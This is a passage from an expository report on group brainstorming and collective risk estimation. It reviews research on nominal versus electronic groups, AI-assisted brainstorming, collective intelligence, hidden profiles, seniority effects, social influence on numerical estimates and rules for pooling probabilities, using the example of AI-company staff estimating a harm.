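In their reply, *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, Dennis and Valacich (1999) agreed that the benefits for small groups are an illusion and that such groups might do better as nominal groups, but maintained that large groups clearly gain from typing together. The critics answered in *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* that neither theory nor experiments had clearly established this gain for large groups (nine or more members).

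Dennis, Pinsonneault and colleagues later found, in *Patterns in Electronic Brainstorming* (2008), that nominal groups produced more ideas than electronic groups in the first part of the session and fewer in the last part. Other people's ideas apparently help most once members have used up their own. They recommend giving electronic groups at least 30 minutes. An experiment that stops everyone after fifteen minutes would therefore tend to favour working alone.

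One reason for the slow start may be that people typing in parallel have to read each other's entries instead of waiting their turn. If twelve employees each type one idea a minute, each of them has eleven new entries to read every minute, or 165 in a quarter of an hour, compared with 45 in a group of four. Members can ignore the screen and keep typing, but then they are in effect working alone. The group must also sort what it has written. Grisé and Gallupe (1999), in *Information Overload*, studied this later task because a tool that helps people produce many ideas may leave them with more ideas and comments than they can organise.

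Researchers also disagree about whether people loaf when they contribute by typing. Shepherd, Briggs and colleagues (1995), in *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Electronic Brainstorming*, argue that loafing reduces the output of electronic groups and that letting people compare their performance with others' can counteract it. Dennis and colleagues varied group size to test for loafing and found none. Neither result is much evidence about whether people loaf when preparing for a meeting, which takes far more effort than typing.

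The dispute matters less for the twelve employees than it may seem, because neither side defends spoken brainstorming. A sensible compromise is for everyone to type alone for the first ten or fifteen minutes, when other people's ideas help least, and then open the shared list and continue. That way, the first scenario somebody posts also can't shape everyone else's thinking from the start.

### Why groups think they did well

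In a 1991 experiment, Gallupe, Bastianutti and Cooper found no difference in productivity between nominal and interacting groups, but the interacting groups felt better about the process. Pinsonneault and colleagues think such feelings explain why organisations keep using group brainstorming, whether spoken or electronic. They add that researchers can be misled in the same way if they measure performance by asking participants how well their group did.

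*Why do we still believe in group brainstorming?* (Jarrett, 2006) describes two experiments in which Nijstad and colleagues tested their explanation that group members notice fewer of their own failures. Hundreds of students, working alone or in groups of different sizes, thought of ways to attract more tourists to Utrecht. Those in groups were more satisfied with their performance and reported fewer times when they failed to think of anything. In the second experiment, some groups had each member work on a different project. These members still had company, but their satisfaction and sense of failure were similar to those of people working alone. The researchers suggest that members normally treat the group's steady progress as a sign that they are productive themselves.

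People may also misremember other members' ideas as their own, or take comfort from seeing everyone else struggle. Whatever the cause, a company that tries a new meeting tool should count the different scenarios employees produce with it, and compare that count with the total from the same number of employees working alone.

### AI as a source of ideas

A generative AI model can list ideas faster than any colleague. It could help by suggesting scenarios that nobody had thought of, or by prompting people to think of more. But it could also give people a reason to stop trying, or lead every group to the same few ideas.

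Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025), in *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, tested an AI assistant in group brainstorming with 24 participants from a Japanese university. Groups of three spent fifteen minutes typing ideas into a Slack channel, for example on how to increase a café's sales. Each participant did this once without AI and once with an assistant, based on GPT-4o mini, that gave three ideas whenever somebody asked. The researchers regrouped people between sessions so that they seldom worked with the same partners twice. The people in a group thought of 8.1 ideas on average with the assistant and 17.4 without it. They supplied about 40% of all the ideas in the sessions with the assistant, which suggests a total of around 20, so the lists were about as long with the assistant as without it. Independent raters saw no significant difference in the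 quality of the human ideas.

Kamada and colleagues suspect social loafing, because people may feel that their own contribution is unnecessary when the AI can do most of the work. Participants' ratings of their own effort fell from 5.7 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. These ratings correlated fairly strongly with the ratings others gave them when there was no AI (0.61), but much less with AI (0.19), so an assistant may make it harder for colleagues to notice who has stopped trying.

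These results are weak evidence for loafing in particular. Each condition had only eight groups, and the session without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the drop. Reading three AI suggestions and deciding what to ask next also takes time that people could have spent on their own ideas.

The experiment doesn't settle whether AI narrows a group's thinking either. With the assistant, ideas were somewhat more alike within groups and somewhat less alike between groups. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both measures covered only ideas written by humans. In two further rounds, the researchers compared groups with AI to individuals with AI. The group members' ideas scored higher for originality (3.9 against 3.2 out of seven), although each person tended to contribute fewer. Human colleagues may partly counteract the influence of an AI's suggestions, but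 the experiment had no individuals working without AI for comparison.

Other researchers have found clearer signs that AI narrows the range of ideas. Kamada and colleagues cite a writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance led people to write stories that raters considered more useful, but that were also more similar to one another. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reported in 2025 that ChatGPT reduces the diversity of ideas in brainstorming. AI assistance can therefore improve individual ideas while making the collection less varied, and for a list of risks the collection matters more. If all twelve employees ask the same model for scenarios before the meeting, their lists may agree because they share a source, so a facilitator would be wrong to treat that agreement as independent confirmation.

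### An experiment on listing the harms of AI systems

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports the experiment closest in subject matter. The researchers asked teams to list the benefits and risks of an AI system and then propose ways to reduce the risks. One system was a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and the other was a medical system for monitoring and allocating kidneys.

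The researchers first designed their assistant in five workshops with 28 people. An early version, based on GPT-4.1, posted ideas every five to seven minutes without being asked. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when asked. In the early stage it gave hints instead of complete ideas, and later it could refine the team's ideas, sort them into groups and look up real incidents in which AI had caused harm.

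They then ran ten more workshops with 54 new participants, a mixture of private-sector workers, researchers and students. For the chatbot, teams worked with or without the assistant and used one of three methods. Some followed chains of consequences outwards from the system's becoming mainstream, some imagined what a particular user would see, think and feel, and some brainstormed freely. For the kidney system, the researchers dropped free brainstorming, which had done worse. That makes ten combinations for ten workshops, so apparently only one team worked under each. The teams listed the following numbers of items:

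| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with the assistant listed 48% more items for the chatbot. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report an increase of 22%, but that figure matches the increase in benefits alone, and their totals imply 41%. Most of the extra items were benefits and mitigations. A company estimating the chance of harm needs the list of risks, which grew by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. With so few teams, a difference of four risks could easily be due to chance.

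Five raters with experience in law or AI engineering scored every item. For the chatbot, they rated the risks from teams with AI as more plausible, probable and severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, the gains were mostly limited to more system-specific risks and more effective mitigations. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. This is plausible, but the raters probably weren't transplant specialists and may have missed differences that a specialist would have seen.

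The ratings also don't show whether AI narrowed the teams' range of risks. The raters' uniqueness score measured whether a risk was specific to the system in question, so a team could score well by listing ten versions of the same specific risk. The researchers did notice that the AI's risks were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people's were more often about society and the long term. An AI developer's staff presumably think about their model's capabilities already, so they might gain less from such suggestions than these teams did.

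Unlike in the Japanese experiment, there is little sign that the assistant displaced people's own thinking. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. If that was true of the chatbot teams, they thought of more than 180 items themselves, against 163 for the teams without AI. This is possibly because the teams wanted to think of their own ideas first and mostly turned to the assistant when they were stuck or short of time. But the two experiments differed in too many ways to show whether the timing was responsible. One participant said that team members became "less critical" of the tool under time pressure, which is a concern for a company that wants its answer within the hour.

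The assistant also changed how people felt about the chatbot. Participants with the assistant were less anxious about the chatbot than those without AI (1.8 against 2.5 on a five-point scale), more confident about assessing its risks, and more comfortable using or recommending it. Yet their teams had listed more risks, and raters considered those risks more severe. The extra mitigations may have reassured them, with good reason, or working with a helpful AI may have made another AI system seem safer. The researchers didn't ask anyone for a probability of harm, so we don't know whether the assistant would have lowered their estimates. The assistant made no significant difference to how people felt about the kidney system.

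Neither case covers an AI company's staff. They know their own systems well, but a general-purpose assistant would have no information about last month's unpublished incidents unless somebody gave it the records. Without those records, it could remind the twelve employees of familiar kinds of failure but couldn't tell them that a monitor had been switched off in March.

The teams also mostly talked, while one member took notes and operated the assistant, so much of the production blocking remained. The researchers recruited individuals instead of existing teams to avoid the effects of earlier relationships, and they leave leadership and power dynamics to future research. The workshops therefore didn't test whether people would add a scenario that would embarrass the person who approves their promotion, or ask the assistant for one in front of that person.

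## Turn-taking, seniority and information that only one person holds

Even if the twelve employees write down their scenarios in parallel, they still have to discuss them, and a few people will probably do most of the talking. A facilitator could even out the turns. That might be fairer, but it would improve the group's estimate only if the quieter employees said something useful that the others would have missed.

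### Equal turns and collective intelligence

The best-known evidence for equal turns comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), which tested whether some groups are better than others at mental tasks in general, as some individuals are. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, with an architectural design problem as the final task.

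Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The researchers used factor analysis to look for a single underlying score, or factor, that would explain as much of the difference between groups as possible. The main factor explained 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second, while the next explained only 18% and 20%. They called the main factor *collective intelligence*, or c. A group's c score predicted how well it played checkers (a correlation of 0.52), but its members' average intelligence did not significantly predict this (0.18).

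Members of some groups wore badges that recorded who was speaking. The more unevenly a group shared its speaking turns, the lower its c score tended to be (the correlation was −0.41, so unevenness accounts for about 17% of the variation in c). Groups also tended to score higher if their members were better at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes (0.26) or if more of them were women (0.23). When the researchers analysed the three factors together, all had similar predictive power, but only the eye-reading score remained statistically significant.

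Of the tasks in the first study, brainstorming and moral judgement are probably the most like the employees' own, since brainstorming produces a list and moral judgement has no answer that anyone can check. These two tasks also correlated least with c, at 0.38 and 0.42, while the rest ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Even the two low figures are somewhat inflated, because each task counts towards the c score. A group could therefore score high on c and still produce a poor list of risks.

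Other researchers doubt that c exists. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed data from six studies and found that a general factor explained only a limited amount of the variation in performance. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argues that a team's performance depends on several things, including leadership, communication and decision-making skills. Woolley and two colleagues replied to the criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

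Bates and Gupta raised a different objection in 2017. They found that the average IQ of a group's members accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ, and that c had no significant relationship with equal turn-taking, according to *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024). If they are right, a company would gain more from inviting the most capable people than from managing how often each person speaks.

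In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. Woolley, a co-author, reports in a review of the field, *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, that group process was more than twice as important as members' individual skills for predicting collective intelligence in the pooled analysis. The processes Woolley describes are how much effort members make, how well they plan the work, and how well they use each member's knowledge and skills, so this finding is not direct support for equal turns.

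The pooled analysis doesn't settle the dispute with the critics either. Rowe and colleagues point out that it included only studies using the team's own online tests, and that most of the published studies it left out reached different conclusions. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), by Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, analysed data from the same number of studies and groups and found strong support for a more complicated, three-factor structure.

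### Would imposing equal turns help?

None of these results shows that making turns more equal would help, because the researchers measured how evenly groups happened to share their turns and did not assign some groups to share them equally. Equal turns may help groups think, but a group whose members all have something useful to say will probably share its turns more evenly anyway. A facilitator can't create that knowledge by calling on people who lack it.

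Two later studies did not find this correlation. Rowe and colleagues recorded 85 Australian students in 29 groups and counted their turns from transcripts. Groups with more uneven turns scored slightly higher on a set of group tests, but the correlation (0.19) was not statistically significant. With so few groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, though that range excludes Woolley's −0.41. Members felt less cohesive in groups with more uneven turns (a correlation of −0.57). A facilitator who evened out the turns might therefore make a meeting more pleasant without making its conclusions more accurate.

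Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave reasoning tests to 105 pairs of people. Unequal turn-taking did not predict how well a pair performed. One cluster of pairs performed much better together than their members' moderate individual scores would suggest, and these pairs shared their turns less evenly than the pairs who performed badly. Perhaps the partner who could see the answer did most of the explaining. But a pair solving a problem with a correct answer is very different from twelve people estimating a risk, and neither member of a pair can stay silent for long without the other noticing.

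The closest thing to a test of an intervention is a study, described by Woolley, in which Glikson and colleagues showed teams how much effort each member was making compared with the others. This raised the teams' collective intelligence, especially when some members were not very conscientious. A similar display might reduce social loafing among an AI company's staff, but someone who stays silent for fear of the director could feel more pressured by it.

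### Measuring participation inequality

Woolley and colleagues measured inequality by the variance of speaking turns, meaning how far members' numbers of turns spread around the average. Suppose that the research director, a product manager, an evaluation specialist and the engineer discuss a scenario and take 22, 10, 6 and 2 turns respectively. The average is 10, so they differ from it by 12, 0, 4 and 8. The variance is the average of the squared differences:

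(12² + 0² + 4² + 8²) / 4 = 56.

Rowe and colleagues used the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is about 7.5 turns here. Both measures would be zero if everyone took ten turns.

The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of income, compares every pair of members instead. The six differences between pairs are 12, 16, 20, 4, 8 and 4, which add up to 64. Dividing this total by the square of the number of members times the average number of turns gives

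G = 64 / (4² × 10) = 0.4.

A Gini coefficient of zero means perfect equality. For four people the maximum is 0.75, when one person takes every turn.

If the same four people talked for twice as long in the same proportions, they would take 44, 20, 12 and 4 turns. The Gini coefficient would still be 0.4, but the variance would rise from 56 to 224. A researcher who compares groups by variance could mistake a long conversation for an unequal one, unless all the groups take a similar number of turns.

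Counting turns also ignores what people say in them. Most of the director's 22 turns might be "OK" or "go on", while the engineer uses two long turns to explain how a safeguard failed. Counting words would correct this, but it would still give a reassuring fact that everybody already knows as much weight as a new one.

### Facts that only one person knows

A *hidden profile* is a test problem that a group can solve only if its members share facts that each holds alone. Suppose all twelve employees know that the model passed its safety tests and that no customer has reported an incident. Based only on these facts, each would put the risk at 2%. But only the engineer knows that a monitoring tool failed for two weeks, only a colleague in the security team knows of odd outside connections, and only the evaluation specialist knows that the safety tests used an older version of the model.

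Suppose also that each worrying fact independently triples the odds of the harm. A 2% risk is odds of 1 to 49. An employee who knows one worrying fact should raise the odds to 3 to 49, or 5.8%, and one who knows all three should raise them to 27 to 49, or about 36%. If the employees share nothing, nine will answer 2% and three will answer 5.8%, for an average of 2.9%. That average is less than a tenth of the estimate they should reach with all three facts, even though each employee reasoned correctly from what they knew.

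Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, began the research on this problem. They proposed that a discussion is a biased sample of what its members know. A simple calculation shows one reason for the bias. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and k people know it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

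With p = 0.2, a fact that all twelve employees know has a 93% chance of coming up, while the monitoring failure, which only the engineer knows about, has a 20% chance. This gap arises even if nobody hides anything or defers to anybody. If a facilitator got everyone to mention twice as much of what they know, the engineer's fact would have a 40% chance of coming up, while the common fact would almost certainly come up, probably several times.

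*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes) lists other reasons researchers have given. Members may have more information than they can remember, and they tend to recall facts that favour the option they preferred before the discussion. An engineer who arrives thinking the model is safe may remember the successful tests more readily than the two weeks without monitoring.

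Mentioning a fact isn't always enough to change anyone's mind. *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, reports two experiments in which people first received their own information about job candidates and then read a record of a group discussion that included every relevant fact. They still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. They seem to have judged new facts in light of the candidate they already preferred. Similarly, if the engineer mentions the monitoring failure, colleagues who already think the risk is 2% may decide that two weeks doesn't matter much. A facilitator would need to make sure that somebody mentions the failure and then ask how it should change the estimate.

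The kind of question may matter too. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) starts from the idea that groups might overlook fewer private facts if they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer. People solving a murder mystery have a reason to keep looking for the decisive clue, whereas people who think they are only giving an opinion can stop once they agree. Employees asked for a probability may well see it as a matter of opinion. They could begin with questions that have demonstrably correct answers, such as whether every safeguard was working throughout the tests.

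In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale also gave groups a mystery to solve. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect. When each member had some clues that nobody else had, groups with members who already knew one another did best, because they pooled their information while the strangers combined their opinions. This is mildly encouraging for a company whose employees know each other, although an engineer and a security specialist from different departments may be close to strangers.

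Preparation may also help. According to the blog post *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which draws on work by Wittenbaum and colleagues, people are more likely to mention facts that only they know if they have tried to recall relevant information before the meeting. Groups whose members disagree also share more of these facts. The company could ask each employee to write down, before the meeting, anything relevant that colleagues in other teams might not know. This takes a few minutes, and the notes would be more useful to a facilitator than a count of turns. A later section describes tests of AI facilitators on hidden profiles.

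### How status affects what people say

The calculation above assumes that everybody is equally likely to mention a fact they know, which is unlikely in a company. If the director speaks first and says that the real danger is customers misusing the model, the others may spend half an hour on customers, and the monitoring failure will seem off topic. If somebody interrupts the engineer partway through describing that failure, the group may never learn about it, because nobody else knows. Interrupting the director matters less, because any of the others can finish the point. People may also need to hear a fact more than once before they remember it or adjust their estimates, and colleagues are probably more likely to repeat something the director said.

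Confident people have some of the same advantages as senior ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Kerr and Tindale which found that confident people often dominate discussions and have more influence on the final decision. Letting them do so isn't always a mistake. In the experiment with pairs, members' confidence when working alone predicted the pair's performance about as strongly as their intelligence did. But those pairs were answering familiar kinds of test questions. Someone estimating the chance of a harm that has never happened has had no opportunity to check whether their confidence is justified.

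A 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson, which Diehl and Stroebe describe, shows that people contribute less when they merely believe that others are more expert. The researchers told members of some brainstorming groups that everyone else had worked in such groups before. They told members of other groups that one person had, without saying who, and made no such claim to a third set. The groups that were told nothing about experts produced the most ideas, and those told that everyone else was experienced produced the fewest. Members who believed that experts were present also reported feeling more inhibited and more reluctant to offer ideas.

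Collaros and Anderson attributed this to evaluation apprehension, because people expect a suggestion to be more likely to look foolish in front of experts. Diehl and Stroebe suggest another explanation. People may have thought their own efforts dispensable, since somebody who believes the other members are better at the task has less reason to try. This would also explain why judges made no difference in Maginn and Harris's study, where participants had nobody to leave the work to.

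An experiment by Kerr and Bruun makes dispensability more plausible. When only the best member's score counted, people who thought they had low ability worked less hard than people who thought they had high ability. When only the worst score counted, the reverse was true. Fear of looking foolish wouldn't easily explain why the more able members worked less hard in that case. But dispensability doesn't explain why Collaros and Anderson's participants said they felt inhibited, so both effects may have been at work.

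These two reasons for staying silent need different remedies. If the engineer is afraid of the director's reaction, an anonymous channel could help. If the engineer assumes that the director has already heard about the monitoring failure, anonymity would make no difference, and the organiser should instead explain what each person's job lets them see that others don't. A meeting at an AI company resembles the condition in which everyone else is presented as an expert, except that the expertise is real. The engineer may then make the especially harmful mistake of assuming that the experts already know a fact that only the engineer has.

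### Speaking in a fixed order

Going round the table makes sure that everybody gets a turn. In a 1972 study that Diehl and Stroebe describe, Bouchard had some brainstorming groups contribute in a fixed order, and anyone without an idea had to say "pass". These groups produced more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe think this is because taking turns reveals who is contributing, which removes the temptation to loaf.

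This seems to conflict with the experiment with lights, in which having to wait for others cut output by more than half. But Bouchard compared groups that took turns in order with groups that talked freely, and people have to wait in both. The fixed order could have improved effort by more than it worsened the waiting. That might not be true in a larger group. If eleven colleagues each speak for thirty seconds, the engineer waits five and a half minutes between turns, even if nobody else has anything to say when the engineer thinks of the supplier's software.

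Allowing people to pass shortens the wait. If eight of the eleven pass, taking two seconds each, the engineer's next turn comes in less than two minutes. A fixed order makes the wait predictable, which may help a little, but a long wait can still interrupt a train of thought. Passing also gives a frightened employee an easy way to say nothing, because "pass" can mean "I have no ideas" or "I would rather not say this in front of my manager".

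The nominal group technique avoids most of this conflict because people write down their ideas before they take turns speaking. The company could also have its most junior employees speak first, so that they don't have to contradict the director, though the engineer would still know that the director is listening. Whatever the speaking order, once the director has given a number, the others can shift their estimates towards it.

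## How discussion changes numerical estimates

Researchers have mostly studied how people influence one another's estimates using questions with known answers, such as the length of a border or the number of sweets in a jar. A one-off risk has no such answer, and the nearest equivalent is the probability a careful person would reach after seeing all the evidence the staff collectively have.

### Why averaging cancels some errors and not others

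If one employee's estimate is three percentage points too high and another's is three points too low, their average is exactly right. Errors rarely cancel so neatly, but an average of many estimates usually has a smaller error than a typical member's estimate. Suppose that n people each miss the right answer by σ points on average (strictly, σ is the square root of the average squared error), and are as likely to be too high as too low. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the group's average is

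σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

Suppose the twelve employees' estimates are typically off by 4 points. If their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the average of their estimates is typically off by only 1.2 points. If ρ is 0.5, the average is typically off by 2.9 points, and asking more people barely helps, since the average of 400 such estimates would still be off by 2.8 points.

People's errors are correlated when they rely on the same evidence or assumptions. If all twelve employees in a group have read a safety report that describes tests of an older version of the model, most of them will probably err in the same direction, and averaging their estimates can't correct the error. Discussion can correct it if an evaluation specialist mentions which version was tested. But discussion can also create shared errors. If everyone moves towards a director's estimate of 1%, they all adopt any mistake behind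 it.

### DeGroot's model

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how opinions change in a group. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, use it to explain the effects of discussion. Each person starts with an estimate, sees some or all of the others' estimates, and then replaces their own with a weighted average of everyone's, including their own. Person i's new estimate is

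wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the current estimates, wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's estimate, and each person's weights add up to one. Somebody who ignores everybody else gives their own estimate a weight of one. The group can repeat the process as often as it likes.

Suppose five junior employees privately estimate the risk at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12%, and the director says 1%. The median of the six estimates is 7% and the mean is 6.8%. If each junior then averages their own estimate with the director's, and the director's stays the same, the juniors' estimates become 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5%. The median falls to 4% and the mean to 3.9%, even if all six people spoke for the same amount of time. The new mean equals a weighted average of the original estimates in which the director's gets 58% of the weight.

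If the juniors keep doing this, their estimates will all end up close to 1%. Even if the director gives the juniors' average a tenth of the weight in each round, everyone eventually settles at only about 2.2%, because the juniors' estimates still move much faster than the director's.

Suppose instead that all six, including the director, move halfway to the group's mean. The range of estimates narrows from 1–12% to 3.9–9.4%. The group looks more united, but the mean stays at 6.8% because the estimates below it rise by as much in total as those above it fall.

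Its members have probably become more accurate, though. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, build on an exact relationship between the errors of individuals and groups:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of the mean + variance of the estimates.

If the right answer is 5%, the six people's estimates are initially off by 4.1 percentage points on this measure, and their mean is off by 1.8. After everyone moves halfway to the mean, the individual estimates are off by only 2.6 points, but the mean is still off by 1.8. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers and found that estimates became more alike in 90% of them. After an unstructured discussion, people who changed their estimates were more likely to make them better than worse, even in groups whose mean got worse. Employees can therefore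 truthfully say that a meeting improved their own estimates even when it did not improve the company's figure.

Moving towards the director may be right if the director is usually more accurate, but the director should almost always move too. According to Pilgrim and Becker, a person whose errors are independent of the group's should give their own estimate a weight of

σ²(group) / (σ²(self) + σ²(group)),

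where each σ is a typical error. If the director is typically 2 points out and the juniors' average is typically 3 points out, the director's own estimate should get a weight of 69%. The juniors' average is 8%, so the director should move from 1% to about 3.2%.

DeGroot's model describes people who exchange only numbers, but in a good discussion they should also exchange reasons. The model's weighted average can't fall outside the range of the group's estimates, even when new evidence justifies a higher or lower one. In the earlier hidden profile example, nobody's private estimate was above 5.8%, but the employees' combined facts justified 36%.

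### Experiments in which people see each other's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see one another's answers and nothing else. They asked 144 students in Zurich six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Working in separate cubicles in groups of twelve, the students answered each question five times. Depending on the question, between answers they saw the average of the group's previous answers, all twelve answers, or no information about the others. They earned money for accuracy and had no financial reason to agree.

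Seeing other people's answers made the students' estimates much more alike without significantly reducing the group's error. When the twelve estimates were sorted, the true answer also fell about one place closer to the edge than before, yet the students became more confident. If the employees' final estimates all lie between 3% and 5%, the company's board may mistake the effect of seeing one another's numbers for strong agreement among twelve experts.

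Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded leaders and persuasion, so the effects might be stronger in a real meeting. Hiding individual answers may not help much, because the true answer moved further towards the edge of the group's range of estimates when students saw only the average than when they saw every answer. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) reports a later experiment in which both kinds of feedback improved accuracy by similar amounts.

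*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that the effect of seeing other people's estimates depends on who sees whose. People in online networks of 40 estimated, for example, the calories in a pictured meal. Each person answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own. In decentralised networks, everyone was connected to four others. In centralised networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's answer.

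In the decentralised networks, the mean became more accurate in 12 of 13 trials, and its error fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations. People who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's did not significantly change their group's mean. In the centralised networks, the change in error depended on the central person's first answer. The error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side.

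If everyone in a decentralised network had moved towards their neighbours by the same proportion, the mean estimate would not have changed. It became more accurate because people with less accurate answers tended to revise them more, which left the more accurate people with more influence. This depends on people holding firm for good reasons, because a director who refuses to move gains influence whether the reason is better evidence or seniority.

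The benefit of decentralised networks may not be reliable. In a preregistered experiment with 4,000 people in groups of 20, Becker and colleagues (2020) found that exchanging numbers improved the mean in only 45% of groups, which is no better than chance. Lorenz and colleagues' finding of little or no benefit is closer to this result than to the 2017 result. A company shouldn't assume that letting staff see each other's numbers will improve its estimate.

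### When discussion helps

The same 4,000-person experiment compared exchanging numbers with talking. Half of the groups discussed their question in a chatroom for three minutes, and this improved the mean in 54% of them, again no better than chance. Discussion improved the mean in 69% of groups where most first estimates were on the same side of the mean as the truth, but in only 40% of groups where most were on the opposite side.

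Becker and colleagues attribute this to people's unequal influence in conversation. If every member is equally likely to be the one who pulls the group towards their own view, that person most likely belongs to the majority. Groups were more likely to improve when their most talkative member started on the same side of the mean as the true answer. But the correlation between talking and accuracy was close to zero.

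This could be a particular problem for estimates of rare harms. Suppose six employees say 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 15%. The mean is 4%, and five of the six are below it, so whoever dominates the discussion will probably pull the mean down. That helps if the right answer is 2%, but not if it is 10%, perhaps because only the person who said 15% knows about a monitoring failure. The group can't tell which is the case from the numbers alone, so it has to ask that person for their reasons.

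*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few first estimates were extremely high, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others, because those members usually pulled the mean away from the extreme estimates. When the estimates were more evenly spread, equal influence was better. An earlier computer model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) also suggested that the effect of influence depends on how varied and accurate the group's first estimates are. These results are only a weak argument for letting the director dominate, since a company worried about extreme estimates could use the median instead.

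*Deliberation in Guesstimation* cites work by Silver, Mellers and Tetlock indicating that discussion improves on individual answers only when the more knowledgeable members are also more confident and contribute more. This condition is more likely to hold when engineers discuss a system they have tested than a harm nobody has seen.

What a group talks about can also affect its estimates. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), 125 groups of four discussed general-knowledge questions in chatrooms and agreed on an answer to each. The agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on the researchers' scale, compared with 1.18 for the averages of the members' first estimates. This confirmed an earlier finding that small groups can do better by reaching a consensus than by averaging.

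The researchers then looked at how the groups had reached their answers. Some had combined the numbers they started with, while others had broken the question into parts, for instance by comparing a tower to a building and multiplying the number of floors by the height of each floor. The groups that relied more on breaking the question into parts tended to be more accurate, although their members' first estimates had been no better.

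To test whether breaking questions into parts caused the improvement, the researchers randomly assigned 30 new groups to do this and 30 others to share and combine their first estimates. The groups that broke up their questions had modestly smaller errors, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). In a further experiment with 160 people, those who broke up questions in groups were more accurate than those who did so alone, possibly because group members corrected one another's assumptions.

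A risk divides naturally into parts of this kind. The employees could discuss how often an agent will get access to the open internet, how often it will then try to break into something, and how often a safeguard will fail to stop it. The director might have to justify the claim that a safeguard fails only once in a thousand attempts, which is easier to challenge than an overall figure of 1%. But the experiments used questions with known answers and groups of strangers who contributed about equally. Employees who left out a whole route to the harm would also get too low an answer, however carefully they estimated the parts.

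### Combining the final estimates

After the discussion, somebody has to turn the employees' estimates into one figure. The mean and the median are the most familiar rules. Another is the geometric mean of the odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes as averaging the logarithms of the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of o = p / (1 − p), so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For n people the combined odds are

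(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

which one then converts back into a probability. For the director and the five juniors, the three rules give these results:

| | Before discussion | Juniors move halfway to the director | Everyone moves halfway to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| Median | 7.0% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.4% | 3.4% | 6.6% |

None of the rules corrects for the juniors' deference. The company could see that estimates had changed only if it had recorded everyone's private estimate before the discussion, and it would still have to ask why people changed their estimates. Delphi and IDEA, which the next section describes, collect estimates before and after people see one another's answers.

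*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) explains that the best rule for combining estimates depends on why people disagree. The mean is right when exactly one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. For example, the director may say 0.01% because a safeguard is supposed to be unbreakable, while an engineer says 10% because it may have a flaw. If each account is equally likely to be correct, the risk is about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds is right in other cases, such as when everybody's estimate repeats the same evidence or exaggerates it to the same degree.

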